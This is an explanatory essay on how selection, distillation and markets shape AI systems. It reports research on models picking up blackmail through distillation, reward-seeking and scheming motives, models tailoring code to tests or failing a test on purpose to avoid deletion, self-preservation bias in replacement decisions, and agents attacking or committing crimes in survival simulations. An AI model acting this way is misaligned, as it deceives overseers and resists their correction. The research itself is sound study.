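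Later work disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 13% without them. Before any training, the figure was 9%.

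Feng and colleagues found that the first of these results came from using one training speed for add-ons of every size. When they tuned the speed for each size, the smallest add-ons transmitted the most. A student with the smallest add-on, trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully retrained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transmitted the preference strongly. Training on 10,000 lists forty times worked less well than training on new ones. So the effect is not an artefact of LoRA, but whether it appears depends heavily on how much data the developer uses and how they use it. These results do not contradict the finding about prompts, because Feng and colleagues used the same standard instructions to train and test their students.

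Some traits do not transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues could not transmit a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. They also could not induce these preferences by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it ran, which suggests that the number lists teach the student such a pattern. Transfer is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covered 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, students also picked up preferences similar to the teacher's, and a competing preference often increased more than the teacher's own.

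A student model is much more likely to pick up a teacher's preference when the two are copies of the same model, though it sometimes does so when they are not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on lists of numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When they came from different model families, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

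The similarity between teacher and student mattered less when the teacher provided more information. In a second method, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for every next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and identical models had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal probably came from the probabilities of the animal names, since transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left those words out.

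Clients can choose between AI agents only by the traits they notice. If an agent sells well and its vendor trains the next one on its outputs, the new agent may also inherit habits that never affected a sale. Most of the evidence for this concerns harmless preferences, so it matters whether agents can pass on worse traits in a similar way.

### Distillation between rival lineages

Some traits can pass from one model to another through the example answers used in fine-tuning. For Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, researchers took an early version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned in this way and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model. When another Gemini model wrote the answers, the trained model picked up two Gemini habits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. When the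 answers came from Olmo's own training set, these habits did not persist. A third Gemini trait, distress at being told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on who wrote the answers. The team took this as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" that is either present or absent, which also makes it less likely that a model's character is passed on as a whole.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found similar inheritance between different companies' models. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron chose blackmail in 26% of test runs, up from 5%. Gemma's answers had no such effect on a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which stayed at 0 to 1%. In another experiment, Meta's Llama 3.2 was trained on Qwen's answers and went from denying about 1% of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests to denying about 35%. Filtering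 out answers on sensitive Chinese topics made little difference, because the filter found only 4 among 20,000.

Replacing examples worked better than removing them. When Conmy deleted the 844 prompts that involved role-play, Nemotron's blackmail rate stayed at 26%, but when another model answered those prompts, it fell to 9%. Google DeepMind had seen the same contrast. A vendor who wants honest successors to an exaggerating sales agent will therefore probably do better to have an honest model rewrite the exaggerations in the agent's transcripts than to delete them.

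Distillation also transmits abilities, which is usually why people do it. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* notes that a developer can cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance this way. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models by extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from them since at least late 2024. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the companies' evasion of access limits and terms of use. They call distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development and cuts costs.

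It is harder to establish whether distillation was the core of their work or only a supplement. The advisory is one government's account of its own companies' rivals. A real test would compare the same model trained with and without the American outputs, but outsiders cannot run it. Still, it seems hard to doubt that distillation contributed something, given how well it works in general.

If fitness includes being imitated, a Claude or GPT model gains offspring whenever a rival distils it. Its owner may lose customers to those offspring, so a trait can spread through the whole industry while the firm that first produced it shrinks.

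### How sharing speeds evolution and blurs lineages

Suppose ten vendors each find one useful improvement a year. After three years, each product has three improvements if the vendors keep their discoveries to themselves, or thirty if they copy one another. But copying gives all ten products the same thirty, so clients can no longer get a better set by switching vendors. Selection can still act on each new improvement during the months when only some products have it.

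AI systems might also borrow code more deliberately than bacteria pick up one another's genes. An article in Stuff on evolvable AI reports a suggestion that a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides it. Laufer and colleagues liken merges to sexual reproduction, because the new model has two or more parents. They expect that if merges become common, nearly all the family trees on Hugging Face could join into one network. Merges were still much rarer than fine-tunes in 2025.

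How many of a system's traits are passed on together depends on what people copy. Copying a weights file transfers every trait of the original, useful or not, while reusing a piece of agent code transfers only one function. Distillation is somewhere in between, and the experiments on inherited blackmail show that distilling a model for one ability may also transfer traits the developer did not seek. Distillation could therefore spread a habit that makes an agent hard to replace, even among vendors who would never have chosen it.

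### Humans and AI as one evolving individual

Separate lineages have sometimes merged into one during evolution. The cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and their AI devices could merge in the same way.

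Selection could act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs varied, reproduced and resembled their parent pairs. Children inherit their parents' genes. In Rainey's scenario, each child would also receive a device running algorithms copied from the parents' devices, and society would require everyone to carry one. Pairs that did well together would then leave more pairs like themselves.

Outside arrangements can cause partners to be inherited together even if they have no natural bond at the start. In an experiment that Rainey reports, 60 small wells each held a mixture of red and green bacteria that differed only in their fluorescent colour. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the wells and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both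 colours survived when they chose the wells closest to an even mixture. For families, law or custom would have to keep the groups separate, as the plate did, and select which ones are copied, as the experimenters did.

Rainey developed the idea with the biologist Michael Hochberg. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the future they imagine, in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the hub for information. Rainey (2026) writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that present-day chatbots fall short of this and show "persistence without descent". Developers keep retraining them, and they may influence which people do well, but no human-AI pair reproduces.

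The family version is difficult in practice because vendors now give millions of households the same model and replace it every few months. Whatever a child inherited would have to be in the assistant's memories and settings, and these would have to remain useful for a human generation, or about 25 years. Rainey points out that parents already hand down devices, subscriptions and configurations, but this is far from a stable rule of inheritance.

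Companies might make this transition sooner, because they don't have to wait for a new human generation. Businesses compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if AI systems held a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, and someone could copy those systems to a new site with new staff. This would remove much of the obstacle Yudkowsky saw, which is that a chief executive cannot be copied. Markets could then favour the business-AI combinations that best reproduce themselves, and such businesses would tend to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Rainey warns that the humans in such a union could end up like the mitochondrion, which is essential to the cell but does not control it. The argument is speculative, but researchers could check whether new branches resemble their parent firm and whether the resemblance affects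 how many branches follow.

### When a deployed system can become a lineage

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh turned the question of inheritance into a proposed safety test, in a reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in July 2026. Regulators usually ask how capable a model is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would add the question "Can this system become a lineage?" and judge the whole agent by five properties:

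1. Replication: it can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
2. Heredity: prompts, memories, add-ons to the weights, tools, code or policies persist from one version to the next.
3. Variation: something changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Selection: rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or the evasion of controls favour some versions over others.
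5. Access: it can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during a single continuous run. Such an agent can change a great deal while its weights stay the same, so a regulator who examined only the model would miss the changes. Rana and Singh therefore want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for things such as prompts, memories, tools and merges. They would also require limits to be in place before release, such as bans on unsupervised deployment by the agent and on its acquiring cloud computing independently.

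These limits are mostly prohibitions. The letter calls for measurable thresholds but does not say how much heredity or variation is too much. A regulator who restricted only systems with all five properties would also allow the filtered sales agent, because it cannot start a copy of itself. Yet the agent has heritable notes, two hundred variants, clients who keep some and cancel others, and access to customer records, and the vendor's monthly copying is enough for selection to work. The lineage records would be more useful here, because they would show which agents the vendor had copied and what each copy had kept.

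## Selection during training and the drive to survive

Training filters an AI system's behaviour before any client sees it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in a vast amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader (a set of tests, a person or another model) scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves more as it did in the attempts that scored well. Over many rounds, behaviour that scores well becomes more common and other behaviour becomes rarer.

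### How training differs from natural selection

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. In 95 of them it tries to solve the problem, and these score 0.4 on average. In the other five it just prints the tests' expected answers, and these score 1. The overall average is 0.43. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the total push towards a behaviour is proportional to its share of the attempts times the gap between its score and the average. For printing the answers, that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.0285. For trying to solve the problem, it is 0.95 × (0.4 − 0.43) = −0.0285, so training moves the model towards printing answers.

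This 0.0285 is also the covariance in the Price equation, with score in place of fitness and *z* = 1 for the attempts that print answers. To that extent, training acts on a model's attempts as a market acts on sales agents. Like natural selection, training cannot favour a variant that never arises. A behaviour that the model never tries has a share of zero, so it gets no push, however well it would have scored. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) suggest that many current models finish training without learning to cheat in ways their graders would have rewarded, because they never tried to during training.

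Unlike natural selection, training involves no reproduction. The same model is adjusted throughout, and the adjustments are calculated rather than random. For every weight, the procedure works out which direction of change would make the better attempts more likely (the gradient), and then moves all the weights a little at once. Because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, strengthening one can alter others. Long-billed birds can do well without changing the beaks of other birds, but a model that earns points by printing expected answers may also start cutting corners in its emails to customers.

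The developer also decides what counts as a good score, and staying in existence is rarely part of it. Boudry quotes Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". That fairly describes a single training run, where a model that scores badly is adjusted rather than discarded. It is less accurate for development as a whole, because companies train several versions, test them and release only some. Even within a single run, particular behaviours can persist or disappear.

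### Four motives that fit the same training record

Mallen and Shlegeris use those habits as their unit of analysis and call them "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the model that affect what it does, perhaps only in certain situations. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions. One of their examples is a circuit that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees in the middle of its view. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. More generally, a pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training, or the developer, to select it.

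Some patterns are motives, which favour whatever actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. To predict how a motive will fare, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram that runs from the model's actions, through test results and reward, to its influence after release. They then ask whether an agent with that motive would also increase its own influence by pursuing it. The motive need not concern survival or reward. For example, an agent that wanted developers to praise it would also gain influence if developers tend to keep the models they praise.

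The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from another model. At least four motives would lead a capable agent to score as highly as possible. The last column of the table describes a test in which researchers truthfully offer the agent a high reward for plainly bad work, and the agent knows that accepting will probably prevent its release.

| What the agent wants | Why it scores well in training | What it would do in the test |
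|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score is the goal | Accept |
| To be deployed | Good scores lead to release | Decline, so as not to be withdrawn |
| A distant result, such as as many paperclips as possible | Release brings the power to pursue it | Probably decline, for the same reason |
| Many small things, through a bundle of habits | Each habit earns points in familiar situations | Depends on which habits the offer triggers |

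Mallen and Shlegeris call agents with either of the first two motives "fitness-seekers", agents with a distant goal "schemers", and the bundles "kludges". The motive that developers usually intend is missing from the table because it is less fit whenever the scoring has flaws. If one test is wrong, an agent that only wants the program to work will lose a point that the others collect.

These motives have very different implications for survival. A pure reward-seeker would accept its own removal tomorrow for a high enough score today. An agent with a distant goal protects itself because surviving helps it reach that goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence, as the planning sales agent did. A bundle of habits may include some that make the agent hard to replace, even if the agent has no representation of replacement, as with the filtered sales agent. Only the agent that wants to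 be deployed values something like its own persistence as an end in itself. So even very strong selection in training doesn't have to produce a drive to survive.

Which motive emerges then depends on what neural networks learn easily. A goal that applies to every task gets reinforced on every task, which gives it an advantage over narrow habits. There are also many more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which would favour schemers if training picked among successful motives at random. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning to connect its distant goal to the score. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen argues that this reasoning may fade if it never changes what the agent does in training, leaving an agent that wants the score, or wants to be selected, for no further reason.

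A reader of the original post objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to acquire. The objection is sound and applies to much of the argument about which motive is most likely. Mallen conceded in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model has a larger gap, because it leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might matter most. The model also barely covers habits that agents pick up from one another after release.

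Even so, the model seems a reasonable guide to some current misbehaviour. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen observes that today's systems often tailor programs to the tests or play down problems in their work, and that such misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. He considers fitness-seekers less dangerous than schemers, because one reward-seeking agent has no stake in another's reward and would readily report that agent's misconduct. It would also take little to satisfy many of them. But their motives could change after release, for instance if one agent adopted a more ambitious goal and passed it to others through shared memory.

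### Tests that separate the motives

The honest offer in the table would in theory expose a reward-seeker, but only if the agent believes it. An agent that suspects a trick may decline for that reason alone. If developers then train away every failure they see, they may be left with an agent that wants to be deployed and takes care not to fail such tests.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for reward-seeking without making the agent an offer. They wrote imitation research papers, news articles and textbooks implying that graders reward one style of programming while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure was

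grader gap = (use of a style when the grader favours it) − (use of that style when the other authority favours it).

If a model used a style 70% of the time when the grader favoured it and 30% when the other authority did, its gap would be 40 points. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so a difference between the two copies cannot arise just because the documents brought a style to the model's attention.

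The team checked the measure on a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. On honesty, a late snapshot's choice to keep a promise to its supervisor depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early snapshot's did.

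This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a concern with the grader beyond particular programming habits, but it does not show a wish to survive. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might value the grader's approval for itself or seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, and their measure cannot tell these apart. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Højmark and colleagues do not need to settle that question, because the gap they report is a difference in observed behaviour.

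Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a reward-seeking model using many of its real training tasks with flaws that let a model cheat. The resulting model was reportedly willing to tamper with its own reward and gave advice on building weapons when asked. The theory predicts the reward tampering, but the weapons advice is harder to explain as a pursuit of reward. Neither behaviour is an attempt to stay in existence.

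### Simulated worlds where agents can die

Other researchers have tested survival directly by putting agents in worlds where they can run out of energy. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. On their 30-by-30 grid, an agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by reaching a food source, and died if its energy ran out. The instructions gave the agents no goal, but they explained death and listed the available actions, which included sharing energy, reproducing, and killing other agents to take their energy.

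In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either along a safe route or across poison. The agent had information that the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Followed the treasure order, safe route | Followed it, through poison |
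|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour, and that larger models were more aggressive. The table supports this only weakly. Five of the eight models never attacked, including the large models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. Three of the larger models walked into the poison every time. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the extra sentence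 and once with it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

Avoiding the poison is ambiguous too. The models that followed the order got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. Setting out does not help an agent complete its task if it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, so its refusal could equally come from recognising this or from a fear of death.

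In a separate test of reproduction, agents could not attack or share. Agents running GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Nobody had told them to reproduce, but each turn's prompt offered reproduction as one of six actions and listed the agent's descendants so far. All the agents ran the same model under the same rules, so the population grew without the inherited differences that selection needs.

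The company Emergence AI ran a longer and more elaborate study, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, and they could propose laws and vote on them. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* explains that agents had to take certain actions to gain energy. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents.

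| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Fewer than in the Gemini town |

The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found the same broad outcomes, although the numbers varied. Fortune (2026) reported the Grok town's 183 crimes, or at least about 4.6 per agent per day, since some agents died early. The Gemini town had about the same rate for the whole 15 days and lost nobody. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke a rule, but they all died because they failed to coordinate. Survival here depended heavily on competence at staying supplied, so the number of agents left alive is weak evidence of how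 much any of them wanted to live.

No town gained a new agent. The three survivors in the mixed town passed a proposal for a newcomer called Lux and published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. The study therefore had deaths without births, which Godfrey-Smith calls culling. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, a more useful result for understanding selection. A developer who selects a model for good behaviour in isolation may not get the same behaviour when it works alongside other companies' models.

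### Familiar stories about AI

Another interpretation is that these agents are continuing stories. Human writing contains many characters who fight to stay alive, and many of them are machines. Anthropic describes language models as something like actors or authors who can simulate many different characters, including the helpful assistant. Boudry uses a similar idea to support a sceptical view. We need not suppose that a chatbot has romantic feelings when it professes undying love, and Boudry interprets its apparent deceptions the same way.

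Experiments show that such stories affect behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about AI systems misbehaving made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about them behaving well cut the misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat for reward, without any examples of it, could make a model cheat more or less.

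The story reading accounts well for much of the Sugarscape experiment. If GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% is real, a single sentence about a game was enough to prevent most of its attacks. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since they became less frequent when the model took the situation for a game. It seems at least as likely that the sentence changed what kind of story the model was continuing. Boudry argues that evolved drives persist across situations, whereas an AI's goals are narrow and depend on context. GPT-4o's behaviour fits that description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's doesn't, since it attacked half the time in both versions. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human text, so they disagree with the story reading mainly about whether to call the result an instinct.

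Tests that vary only the agent's own stake cannot show whether it has a drive to survive or is playing a role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same upgrade decision twice, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement, with identical performance figures. If the model favours itself both times, the figures can't be the reason. But a model that plays whatever role it is given would also favour itself both times. Role-playing could also explain why agents in *SurvAIval* failed a knowledge test more often when a high score would lead to their deletion, because a character in a story would have the same motive to fail.

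Stories in the training data explain the differences between companies' models less well. The companies do not publish their full training data, but all of them rely heavily on the same public writing, and yet GPT-4o usually attacked its starving neighbour while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually fed it. Later training probably caused the difference. The grader gap is clearer evidence that later training matters, because every snapshot in that test came from the same training run and so had the same pretraining, yet the gap widened as reinforcement learning continued. Training may well have turned the assistant into a character who cares about grades, as a defender of the story reading could argue, but selection would still be part of the explanation, because the scores determined which character the model came to play.

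The two readings are therefore compatible. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including some who try to stay alive, and later training strengthens whichever ones score well. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers could pretrain two models, one with stories about AI and one without, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and compare how often they resist replacement after each stage. If resistance grew equally in both, the stories would not be needed to explain the growth. If it grew only in the model trained on the stories, developers could remove much of the problem by changing the pretraining data.

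## How companies and markets select AI systems

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists argued that selection can produce apparent optimisers. Most economic models assume that firms maximise their profits, although few managers know enough about future costs and demand to do so. The economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that the managers' intentions don't matter, because firms that lose money go out of business. The survivors tend to be firms whose practices suit the conditions, whether they arrived at those practices by calculation or by accident.

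Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers knew. If the stations move to another road, the drivers stranded on that road set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

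Milton Friedman (1953) used similar reasoning to defend the assumption of profit maximisation. Critics had objected that businesspeople do not describe their decisions that way. Friedman answered that economists should look at what firms do, because asking managers to explain their decisions is about as informative as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

Alchian made the more modest claim that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. It has to beat only its actual competitors, who may all be lazy. It may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival therefore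 doesn't prove skill unless we know how many firms started. The same applies to an AI model that stays popular for two years, since developers have published well over a million others.

Yudkowsky's objection that corporations hardly reproduce has less force here, because firms can also grow. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes models in which firms reinvest their earnings. If prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. In the Price equation, a firm's fitness would be the factor by which its capital grows. But growth, like culling, cannot produce a better practice than the best one already in the market.

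### A repeated bet

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this kind of selection favours the people with the most accurate beliefs. In a simple model from *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), either event A or event B happens in each round, and traders divide their money between the two. Those who backed the event that happens share the whole pot, in proportion to what they staked on it. In this example, A has a 60% chance of happening in each round, and two traders start with equal wealth. One knows the odds and always splits her money 60/40 between A and B. The other thinks the two events are equally likely and splits his 50/50.

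When A happens, the ratio of her wealth to his grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When B happens, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Since A happens in 60% of rounds, the typical growth per round is

1.2<sup>0.6</sup> × 0.8<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.02,

or about 2%. After 100 rounds in which A happens 60 times, she has 1.2<sup>60</sup> × 0.8<sup>40</sup> ≈ 7.5 times as much as he has, which is 88% of all the money.

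The price of a claim that pays 1 if A happens is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It rises from 0.55 to about 0.59 by the end. Blume and Easley show that the traders' shares of wealth change by the same formula as Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. An outsider watching the price could think the traders had learned the odds, although neither has changed their mind.

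Luck can leave the trader with the wrong belief ahead even after many rounds. This happens in about 18% of 100-round games, when A happens 55 times or fewer, but in less than 0.1% of 1,000-round games. Few companies can compare AI models over a thousand similar rounds before the next generation arrives.

More generally, a trader's long-run fate depends on a survival index,

*s* = log *β* − *I*,

where *β* is the share of wealth that the trader reinvests each round and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. For a trader who thinks that A has a chance of *p*,

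*I* = 0.6 log(0.6/*p*) + 0.4 log(0.4/(1 − *p*)).

Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually loses everything. The accurate trader has an *I* of 0, the 50/50 trader has 0.020, and a 70/30 trader has 0.023. If only the 50/50 and 70/30 traders were in the market and both reinvested at the same rate, the 50/50 trader would win and the price would settle at 0.50, which is wrong. Reinvesting more can also outweigh accuracy. If the accurate trader reinvests 95% of her wealth each round and the 50/50 trader reinvests 98% of his, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040, so she eventually loses everything.

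Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a much more general version for complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome. Survival in these markets depends only on traders' beliefs and patience, and among equally patient traders the market selects for accurate beliefs. The result can fail in incomplete markets. For example, over-optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that well-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and their share of the wealth then dwindles to nothing.

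Markets for AI are very incomplete, in that companies usually can't buy contracts that pay out if their suspicions about a model prove correct. A company that suspects a popular model of writing insecure code can avoid using it. If the company is right, it saves itself some trouble but doesn't take any money from the companies that were wrong.

### When the survivors are not the best firms

Profit and survival can also conflict. Blume and Easley's survey describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose profits are partly random. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out any reserves above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms with the best chance of lasting indefinitely follow other rules. Over time, selection may therefore favour firms that act as if they pursued their own survival over firms that do what their owners would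 most like. This is the closest the economic literature comes to a selected optimiser, and it does not require a manager who wants the firm to last forever.

The best strategy also depends on who else is in the market. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley showed that prices shift as capital moves between firms, changing how firms rank by profitability. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Similarly, AI sales agents may sell more by exaggerating while most agents are honest, because customers believe what they read. That advantage could disappear once customers have learned to discount every claim.

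### What survival consists of for an AI model

Wealth is the only measure of success for a trader in the betting model, but an AI model can succeed or fail in several ways, which don't always occur together. People may adopt it, it may earn revenue, developers may train it further to make new models, rivals may imitate it, and its owner may retire it.

The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and the committees published the investigation on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and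 calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had paid no Chinese developer anything, so adoption and revenue give very different measures of Qwen's success there.

This breaks the link between use and revenue that the economic theory depends on. A trader's winnings pay for the next bet, but Airbnb's use of Qwen brings Alibaba no money to train the next version, so the funding has to come from elsewhere. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. In the betting model, this outside money works like a higher rate of reinvestment and can keep a lineage growing even if a rival has the better product. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would partly restore the link.

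Further training can produce a new model that few people recognise as a descendant of the original. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its widely used flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Companies can often retire an AI model easily. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It could switch away from most of its uses almost immediately, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. This is mild evidence that the filtered sales agent is not typical, because most of the models were easy to replace and the one slow case seems to be due to the surrounding software, not to anything the model did. An individual user's attachment to a chatbot can be harder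 to overcome than these technical obstacles.

### What buyers can and cannot observe

Buyers can compare models on price, speed and performance on their own work. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash's research lab found that two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5, were better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. Buyers can make such comparisons quickly and may drop the losing model within weeks.

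Other traits are much harder to see. Cursor's customers did not know that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model until an independent developer identified it. Some behaviour appears only in unusual situations. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), in its summary of the House investigation, mentions research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt referred to politically sensitive topics. A company that tests a model only on ordinary programming tasks would not find this.

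Better tests would help more with faults that hurt the buyer of an AI system than with faults that hurt other people, because the buyer has little reason to test for the second kind. If a shop's AI sales agent exaggerates, the shop gains the sale, and its customers bear most of the harm unless they complain or sue.

Even when buyers choose a model for its safety, that trait may not be passed on. Bot Mutiny reports that spending an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Anyone who found the refusals inconvenient could therefore remove them cheaply and publish the modified model. In the Price equation, selection for refusing dangerous requests could then be positive, but the transmission term could cancel it.

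### Moloch's Bargain

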